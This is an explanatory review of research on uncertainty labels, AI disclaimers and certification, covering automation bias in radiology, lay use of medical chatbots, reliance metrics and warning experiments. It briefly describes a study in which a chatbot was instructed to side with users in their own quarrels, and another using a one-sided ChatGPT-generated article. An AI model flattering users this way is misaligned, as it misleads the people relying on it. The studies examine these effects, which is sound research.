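# Uncertainty labels, certification requirements and reliance on AI outputs

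## What labels and certification are meant to change

People often follow advice from artificial intelligence (AI) when it is wrong, and sometimes ignore it when it is right. Uncertainty labels and certification requirements are two proposed remedies. An uncertainty label is any mark that shows an output may be wrong, such as a notice under a chat window, a phrase of doubt inside an answer or a percentage beside a diagnosis. Certification is a formal statement, usually by an outside body, that a product, organisation or person meets a stated standard. Chatbot companies already display warnings in their products, and the European Union's AI Act includes a system of checks and marks.

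### Reliance and trust

Labels and certification are both meant to change reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on an AI output, for example by changing one's answer to match it. Reliance differs from trust, an attitude that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The two often move together, but not always. A clerk may distrust the software an employer requires and still follow it. Conversely, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

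A warning label can lower people's trust in a chatbot without reliably changing its influence on them, so measuring trust alone can make a label look more effective than it is. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably change how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

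Over-reliance means following an AI output when doing so makes the decision worse or fails to improve it. Under-reliance means ignoring an output that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when the AI is wrong, which requires telling good advice from bad. How much people rely on AI is a poor measure of whether they can do this. Raees and Papangelis note that people who accept every suggestion from a very accurate system will make good decisions on the whole, but they are merely complying and will also accept its errors. A measure that makes people rely on AI less therefore does not necessarily help them rely on it at the right moments.

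### Errors in both directions

A well-known example of over-reliance comes from radiology. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

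Inexperienced readers chose the correct grade for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

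These numbers compare readings made after right suggestions with readings made after wrong ones, not readers using AI with readers working alone, so some of the gap may come from the cases themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to bad advice, but it doesn't estimate how often such advice would mislead them in a screening clinic.

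A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI, using nine readers and 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's false finding. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the AI. This is a more hopeful result for expertise than the mammography study's, though nine readers is a very small sample.

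People can also over-rely on an AI by trusting it when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with AI support. Labels on individual findings can't warn readers about these cancers, because there is no finding to label.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry about the opposite error. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of medical problems, from a set of ten, and asked what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. Some participants consulted one of three large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots: GPT-4o, Llama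 3 or Command R+. The control group used what they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and familiar health websites.

When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

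Only part of this loss is under-reliance. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information, and trusting the answer more would not have fixed that. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, roughly twice as often as users included one in their final answer, so users left out much of the correct advice they received.

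The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had copied down every suggestion. These users were not simply too suspicious of the models. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A warning to be more careful with AI would have done little to help such users tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

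The data are from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between how well the model performs alone and how well people perform with it. Doctors have shown a similar gap. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

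Under-reliance on a good AI makes results worse. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading. A label that led those radiologists to discount all of the AI's outputs would presumably have reduced that gain.

### The steps from a label to a better decision

A label can improve a decision only if the user takes several steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) reviews hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, in systems such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's help tool. It distinguishes four steps, in which the user must doubt the answer, try to check it against another source, succeed in the check, and change the decision. Labels add a step at the start, because the user must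 first notice the label.

Losses compound over the five steps. If, for illustration, four in five users get through each step, only about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) reach the end.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) observes that disclaimers work only when users notice them, understand them and see them as relevant to the decision at hand, and that users stop paying attention to them when they are repeated. Asking users afterwards is a poor way to find out whether they noticed a disclaimer. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of participants who had seen a short notice that they were talking to an AI remembered it, and 79.1% remembered a longer disclosure about the chatbot's intent to persuade. But 29.5% of the control group, who had not been shown an AI label, also reported remembering one.

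Many people already doubt AI outputs in general. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% called its results very trustworthy. Most users therefore learn nothing new from a reminder that AI can err, and they still lack a reason to doubt a particular answer.

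About 75% of people who answered the survey's question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overstate good habits, and those who check only some of the time can easily miss wrong answers. People who use a chatbot to get a task done are not normally evaluating it, and Blanchard and colleagues cite research on conversation showing that people seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

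A check can also fail, and how likely it is to succeed depends a good deal on the task. A radiologist can look again at the spot an AI has flagged on a mammogram with little effort. Checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps doctors more with reading mammograms than with diagnosing complicated patients. The hypothesis is reasonable, but no trial in the review tested it.

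Blanchard and colleagues note that someone may reject an answer without having found an error in it. A label that has this effect lowers reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. To help users tell the two apart, a label must either lead to a successful check or itself indicate which answers are likely to be wrong.

Existing research seldom shows which of these things happened. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies and class all of them as examining reliance, the last step, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. No study examines both verification and skepticism. If a warning has no effect, users may have missed it, believed it but lacked the time to check, or checked and found nothing, and each problem needs a different fix.

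### Kinds of uncertainty label

Labels differ most usefully in whether they vary with the answer.

| Kind of label | Example | Does it vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | "ChatGPT can make mistakes", shown with every output | No |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but" at the start of an answer | From answer to answer |
| Confidence score | A probability beside each suggested diagnosis | From answer to answer |
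| Highlighting | Coloured marks on the words about which the model is least confident | Within an answer |
| Notice of missing data | A statement that the system has no source data on the question | From question to question |
| Description of weak spots | A note that the system often errs on a certain type of case | By type of case |

A standing warning is the easiest of these to implement, but because it never changes, it cannot help a user choose between two answers from the same system. Labels that vary can help if they reflect how likely each answer is to be correct. A score of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten answers with that score are right, a property known as calibration.

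Descriptions of weak spots, unlike the rest, are meant to make users doubt particular kinds of content. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubt prompted by the response itself, for example because it contradicts something the user knows, from doubt prompted by recognising a risky kind of content, such as a citation, a figure or a clause in a policy. The second kind would be valuable because fluent falsehoods often show no sign of being false. But no study in their review compared users' scrutiny across different kinds of content, so its effect is still largely assumed.

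### Certification and accreditation

Certification applies to the system, or the people and organisations around it, rather than a single answer. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) calls a supplier's statement about its own product a "declaration" and uses "certification" only for statements by a third party. The standard adds that such a statement does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

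Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes it as the answer to the question of who certifies the certifiers. In AI, a company can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. ISO (2025) later published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates, and accreditation bodies can assess those bodies against it. Accreditation is not generally compulsory, so a certificate may come from an unaccredited body.

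An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about a company's procedures. It does not show that the company's chatbot gives correct answers, though a user may read it that way.

Certification can affect reliance in two ways. First, users may see a certification mark and adjust how much they rely on the system. Like a standing warning, the mark is the same on every output, right or wrong, but it encourages reliance instead of discouraging it. Second, a law or contract may forbid the use of uncertified systems. Users then do not have to notice a mark or check answers to avoid those systems, because the systems never reach them. However, the ban does not help users with errors made by certified systems, and a badly chosen standard may exclude a system that would have improved decisions.

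A CE marking can serve as both a label and a sign of certification. The EU AI Act's *Article 48* requires a visible CE marking on high-risk AI systems, or on their packaging or documents where that is impracticable. Systems provided digitally need a digital marking that is easy to reach, for instance through the interface. The marking indicates that the system conforms to the Act's requirements, and it is followed by an identification number if an outside "notified body" is responsible for the conformity assessment. Without that number, the marking is closer to a declaration by the provider than to certification, a distinction few users are likely to draw. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, acknowledges delays in both the technical standards and the national frameworks for conformity assessment.

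## How reliance is measured and what a label can improve

To find out whether a label helps people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, an experimenter needs to know what they would have answered without the AI. Usually, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers it again. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 used this order.

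### The two-stage experiment

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used the two-stage design to compare plain advice from GPT-4o with three altered versions of it. One added a disclaimer, another highlighted uncertain words, and the third left out the final answer. Each of the 400 paid online participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was good or bad.

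Reliance can be measured only when a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. If the first answer already matches the advice, the second usually will too, whether the AI persuaded the person or the person never read what it wrote. Bo and colleagues dropped the matching cases, which left 87.1% of the logic answers and 88.8% of the estimates. For the jars, they counted advice within about 10% of a person's own guess as a match, because someone who guessed 700 may see no real difference in a suggestion of 750.

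Answering first makes people think about the problem, and this alone may make them more resistant to bad advice than people who go straight to a chatbot. It is uncertain how much the order matters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups, but the experiment covered only one task.

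### Four outcomes and three ratios

Each disagreement ends in one of four ways, depending on what the person does and whether following the advice would have improved the answer. Bo and colleagues abbreviate LLM as L and self as S.

| | Advice would improve the answer | Advice would not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | Positive AI reliance (PL) | Negative AI reliance (NL), or over-reliance |
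| Person keeps the first answer | Negative self-reliance (NS), or under-reliance | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

The right-hand column includes cases where both answers are wrong, so someone who switches from one wrong option to another on a logic question counts as over-relying, even though their score stays the same. Bo and colleagues defend this by arguing that people learn more when they work on the problem themselves. With estimates, wrong advice can still be worth following. If a jar holds 856 jellybeans and someone has guessed 300, a suggestion of 600 is much closer.

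People who estimate a number can also follow advice part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who guesses 600, receives advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means keeping the first guess, and a weight of 1 means adopting the advice in full. The formula can give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant moved from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded weights above 5 or below −5 from their analysis of this measure.

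A researcher must also decide how much movement counts as reliance before sorting estimates into the four outcomes. When Bo and colleagues counted any shift above 0.01, people relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials. The share fell to 60.7% with a threshold of 0.5 and to 32.7% with a threshold of 0.99. A figure for how often people follow AI advice is hard to interpret without the threshold. A high weight of advice also doesn't show good judgement, since people can move all the way to an inaccurate number.

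Bo and colleagues use three ratios to measure judgement:

- Relative AI reliance = PL / (PL + NS), the share of helpful advice that people follow.
- Relative self-reliance = PS / (PS + NL), the share of unhelpful advice that people reject.
- Appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance / (1 − relative self-reliance).

The denominator of the last fraction is the share of unhelpful advice that people follow, so the ratio compares two switching rates. A ratio of 1 means people switch as often when the advice is unhelpful as when it is helpful, and a higher ratio means they switch more often when it is helpful.

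All three ratios have the advantage that, unlike accuracy, they don't depend directly on how much of the advice in an experiment was good. The next example shows how accuracy depends on it.

### A worked example

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 questions, exactly one of them is right each time, and the AI is right on 70. The user can't tell which 70, and switches to the AI's answer 80% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong. This user gets 56 questions right by switching (80% of 70) and 6 by not switching (20% of 30), for a total of 62.

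A warning that makes the user more cautious about every answer alike might reduce switching to 60%. Over-reliance would then drop from 24 cases to 18, which an experimenter could truthfully report as a success. But under-reliance would double from 14 cases to 28, and the user would get only 54 right.

If the AI is right on only 30 of the 100 questions, the same warning raises the score from 38 to 46. The user behaves identically in both cases, and the appropriate reliance ratio stays at 1 throughout.

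By contrast, when a label varies with the answer and gives real information about it, the user switches in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong.

| | Right answers if the AI is right on 70 | Right answers if the AI is right on 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No label, 80% switching | 62 | 38 |
| Uniform warning, 60% switching | 54 | 46 |
| Informative label, 90% and 40% switching | 81 | 69 |

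The informative label performs best in both columns, and its appropriate reliance ratio is 2.25. But the ratio can mislead on its own. A user who follows 90% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2, and so does a user who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice. If the AI is right on 70 of 100 questions, the first user gets 79.5 right on average and the second gets 35.5. Reports should therefore give both switching rates alongside the ratio.

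Most real labels will fall somewhere between the uniform warning and the informative label, reducing both good and bad switches by different amounts. Let *p* be the share of these disagreements in which the AI is right. A label that lowers switching by *a* percentage points on right advice and by *b* points on wrong advice raises the score only if

*b* / *a* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.7, the label must reduce the rate of wrong switches by more than 2.33 times as many percentage points as it reduces the rate of right switches. When *p* is 0.5, the reduction in wrong switches only has to be larger than the reduction in right ones.

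This treats all errors as equally bad, though they often aren't. In the example, the warning prevents 6 cases of over-reliance and causes 14 of under-reliance. It would still be worthwhile if a case of over-reliance did more than 2.33 times as much harm as a case of under-reliance, as might happen when the AI proposes an irreversible treatment and the user would have chosen to wait. So a uniform warning that lowers accuracy can still be justified, but only by the relative harm of the errors.

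Bo and colleagues found that the changes they tested generally reduced over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. But the example assumes that the warning reduces good and bad switches in the same proportion, and with real people it may reduce bad switches more. The warning cannot show them which answer is wrong, but it may prompt them to check, or to keep their own view mainly when they have good reason to be sure of it.

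### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

In the example, the unlabelled user makes 24 errors from over-reliance and 14 from under-reliance, so the user seems to follow the AI too much. Yet a user who followed it every time would get 70 right instead of 62, which suggests following it more.

Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published research. Teams of people and AI often do better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little, yet a count of their mistakes suggests that they rely on it too much. The researchers argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two failings. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases.

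Their account uses statistical decision theory, which judges a decision rule by the average payoff it yields. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person's actual payoff with three others:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer.
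- The benchmark is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to pay off.
- The constrained benchmark is the best payoff that this ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, the payoff lost by following the AI at the wrong rate. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual payoff is the discrimination loss, the payoff lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between benchmark and baseline to compare experiments on one scale.

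In the worked example where the AI is right on 70, suppose the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right and so scores 100. The losses, measured in right answers, are as follows.

| | Actual score | Best score at the same switching rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 62 | 90 | 10 | 28 |
| Uniform warning | 54 | 90 | 10 | 36 |
| Informative label | 81 | 95 | 5 | 14 |

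With the uniform warning, the user goes from switching 10 points too often to switching 10 points too rarely, and the reliance loss stays the same. Most of the loss comes from switching in the wrong cases, which the warning makes worse.

If the user instead has no way to tell from a case who is right, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, and the user who switches 80% of the time is following it too little. Whether a given rate of reliance is too high therefore depends on what the user could have known as well as on how good the AI is.

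Guo and colleagues applied the account to three existing experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people LSAT questions and an AI about as accurate as they were, with or without explanations of its answers. People using the AI did better than either did alone, but fell well short of the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

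In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker gained little by consulting the participants as well. The experiment can therefore hardly show whether a label helps people combine their own judgement with an AI's. But one result complicates the case against uniform labels. People who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a coloured heatmap explaining each prediction, with a similar reliance loss. The accuracy figure was presumably useful because people could weigh it against their own confidence in each case. A standing notice that gives the AI's accuracy may therefore help more than one that only mentions that mistakes happen.

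The discrimination loss may be overstated, because in their main analysis Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark from the same observations on which they scored it. They acknowledge that this makes the benchmark an upper bound, and report that a more conservative estimate supports the same conclusions. Their account also limits the decision-maker to the two answers on offer, so it leaves out a user who looks the matter up and finds that both are wrong.

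### When the AI is usually better than its user

Whether a general warning improves decisions depends on whether the person or the AI is more often right when they disagree, and in some fields this has shifted a long way towards the AI. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, of the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system coordinates several AI agents, which Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) compares to a panel of doctors discussing a difficult case. It starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in.

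EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

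The study compared doctors with the AI without showing them its advice, so it did not measure reliance. But the scores set a minimum for how often the AI was right in disagreements where exactly one side was right. The AI was wrong on 17% of the hard cases. Even if the doctors had been right on all of those, the AI would have been right in 79% of such disagreements. For the emergency cases, the minimum is 73%. If the two sides' errors were unrelated, the figures would be about 90% and 82%.

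At 90%, a warning would break even only if it reduced switching to wrong advice by about nine times as many percentage points as switching to right advice. If it reduced switching to right advice by 12 points, it could not break even, because it would have to reduce switching to wrong advice by more than 100 points. There is also less to gain. Again assuming unrelated errors, a doctor who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would score about 89% on the hard cases, only six points more than the AI alone.

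These figures illustrate the problem better than they predict what would happen in a hospital. The cases were simulated, and the physicians worked alone, whereas a patient with a baffling illness would normally see specialists. EconoTimes notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft plans to compare the system with physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has given no start date.

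A warning designed for a weak model can become harmful if the company switches to a stronger model and keeps the warning. Bo and colleagues suggest that avoiding under-reliance may become the priority as AI becomes more accurate than people. Users would still need labels that pick out likely errors, since a doctor who always followed MAI-DxO would have repeated its mistakes on 17% of the hard cases.

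### Limits of the measures

Experiments on labels usually differ a lot from hospital work, and even from everyday chatbot use. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28 plus a bonus of up to $0.26, and the median participant finished in under ten minutes. With so little at stake, people may accept advice they would question if their health or job depended on it. The payment scheme may also have distorted the results. Participants could earn a bonus on both their first and second answers, so an unsure participant could give two different answers to improve the chance of earning at least one bonus. The measures would count this as reliance on the AI.

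Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong by design. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but it makes caution far more useful than it would be with a good model. The effect of a label on accuracy in such an experiment is therefore a poor guide to its effect in practice. The switching rates are a better guide, but only if people treat an AI that is often wrong the same way as one that seldom is.

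The participants are also unrepresentative of professional users. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI. The measures tested, which include explanations as well as labels, improved appropriate reliance in 7 studies, worsened it in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6.

The most serious gap in studies of warnings that tell people to verify an answer is that many participants cannot do so. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, and the advice was fixed text, so participants could not ask follow-up questions. They could reread the problem and think again, but the experiment could not show whether the disclaimer would have led them to look anything up. It also covered only four questions in one sitting, so it could not show whether people would still notice the disclaimer after seeing it every day for a month.

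## Standing warnings that the AI can make mistakes

ChatGPT shows users the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Other major chatbots have similar notices. A company can add one without knowing which answers are wrong. However, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures in their review. Warnings had no effect in some experiments and prevented many errors in others.

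### Experiments in which warnings changed little

The most direct test of ChatGPT's own wording is a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). For each of three written cases, students chose between two possible diagnoses, read an explanation, presented as ChatGPT's, of why the other was correct, and could then change their answer. Students who saw the warning displayed prominently with the explanation changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not see it.

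The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Applied to a switching rate of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to rates from about 8% to about 32%. The trial found no sign of an effect, but it was too small to rule out that the warning halves or doubles the rate of switching. It also could not show whether students relied on the AI appropriately, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not clearly making a mistake.

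ChatGPT's disclaimer also failed to counter deliberate misinformation. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports a first experiment with 603 American adults. Most read a one-sided, ChatGPT-generated article favouring trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. One group saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article. Another group read a 174-word passage before the article, explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. A control group read an unrelated article. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, their agreement with seven statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

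The article made people agree more with the theory, and the disclaimer reduced neither that effect nor their trust in AI. The agreement data were nearly six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one. The longer passage lowered trust, but the article influenced people who had read that passage about as much as everyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern with their banner about chatbots that side with the user.

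In a second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues compared a longer passage discrediting AI with a 77-word correction. The correction, shown after the article, said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised the main objections to the theory. The passage again lowered trust but had no statistically clear effect on agreement (p = 0.071). The correction did lower agreement, and people who read both were statistically indistinguishable from the control group. However, the passage and the correction did not differ significantly in their effects. The researchers suspect that people who had learned to distrust AI in general knew too little economics to see what was wrong with the article's arguments.

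Someone may also notice a warning, believe it and decide that the AI is worth using anyway. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that readers judged the same people to be more confident and more politically extreme when AI had helped them write. Writers said they would dislike seeming more extreme, but in 63.0% of cases they still preferred the AI's paragraph to their own.

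A follow-up with 669 writers tested whether a warning would change this. Each participant wrote a paragraph of political opinion, received an AI version that they could edit, and then chose between the two. Everyone outside the control group had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing. Some pop-ups described effects that earlier writers had disliked, such as making their opinions seem more extreme, some described effects they had welcomed, such as clearer writing, and some described both. Writers in the control group edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the pop-ups reliably changed either figure.

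These pop-ups were about the impression a text makes, not factual mistakes, so the result may not apply to a notice about accuracy. But they were more specific than ChatGPT's notice and much harder to miss. Many writers may have thought the trade-off worthwhile. In the main study, just over half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

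Other researchers have measured what people think of AI text, not what they do with it. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific information written by AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference to the text's credibility, but two other disclaimers, one describing AI's limitations and one describing its strengths, each raised it.

A warning might therefore increase people's confidence in a system by making it look honest. One of the 52 participants in *The Transparency Trap* gave this reason for having more confidence in an AI with a disclaimer. But the study offers little support beyond such remarks, because it relied on people's own ratings of how much a disclaimer had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, those ratings averaged between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with a disclaimer, depending on its position and type, and 3.12 even for texts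 without one.

### Experiments in which warnings reduced errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Participants played the part of doctors and sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI labelled each of the first 60 samples as positive or negative. It got ten wrong, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

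In the first experiment (175 students), one group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment (198 people) and the third (243 people) used a general message that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also included a group that never had the AI's help. The table gives the error rates for the mix of colours that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two subgroups.

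| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Told that 20% is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | Told that 80% is correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

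Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's error rate works better than stressing its accuracy. The averages from the first experiment are consistent with this, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The only clear difference was between the group told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and the group told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the trials with the AI. They also cite an earlier experiment by Kim and Song, in which people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations after reading either its accuracy or its error rate, and the effect did not differ between the two. Giving people a figure may therefore matter more than how it is phrased.

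The students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its bad advice most often, even though they knew roughly how often it was wrong. Asked at the end, they estimated an error rate of 22.3% on average. The true figure was 16.7%, and both of the other groups overestimated it by more.

The second and third experiments used the same warning and almost the same procedure, but the warning cut errors by about 13 percentage points in one and 3 in the other. Individual participants varied so much that a true reduction of about nine points would fit both results, based on a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations.

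Even nine points would be small compared with the harm the AI did in this task. People who never had its help made errors on 4% of these samples, compared with 32% for people who had both its help and the warning. The researchers also argue that the warning kept people from repeating the AI's errors after its help ended. In the third experiment, the warned group then no longer differed significantly from people who had worked alone, while the unwarned group still did. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly.

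Warned participants did about as well as the others on samples where the AI was right, which suggests the warning did them no harm. But the task was a poor test of this, because most samples were so easy that people could ignore good advice and still get them right. Vicente and Matute themselves mention an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

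The experiment by Bo and colleagues was better suited to detecting such a drawback because its participants often needed help. They answered only 36.0% of the law-test questions correctly on their own. The disclaimer began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the model might not know the user's full situation. The other two altered versions highlighted uncertain words or left out the final answer.

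The next table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer and how often they followed advice that would not. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, following the advice means they moved their estimate more than halfway towards the AI's number.

| Version of the advice | Law test: helpful advice followed | Law test: unhelpful advice followed | Jars: helpful advice followed | Jars: unhelpful advice followed |
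|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the law questions, the disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62. People followed less of the bad advice and, if anything, slightly more of the good advice. The versions that used highlighting or left out the answer reduced over-reliance further, but people who saw them also followed less of the good advice, a drop that was not statistically significant.

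With the jars, no version improved the ratio significantly. The disclaimer reduced how often people followed helpful advice by 6 points and unhelpful advice by 8. If those differences are real, the disclaimer would improve more decisions than it worsened only when the AI's number was the better one in fewer than about 57% of disagreements. Leaving out the answer was worse still, apparently because many people didn't bother to do the small calculation needed to find out what the AI was recommending.

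The evidence for the success on the law questions is weak. Bo and colleagues compared each of the three versions with plain advice four times, once on the law questions and once at each of three thresholds for the estimates, which makes twelve tests of the ratio. Only one was significant, at p = 0.04, and they did not correct for the number of tests. If the twelve tests had been independent and no version had worked, at least one would still have been significant almost half the time.

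Another result is consistent with this. Among people who followed the AI on the law questions, only those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from bad advice than from good. Whatever effect the disclaimer had, it added little to the time they spent on the advice.

### Why the results differ

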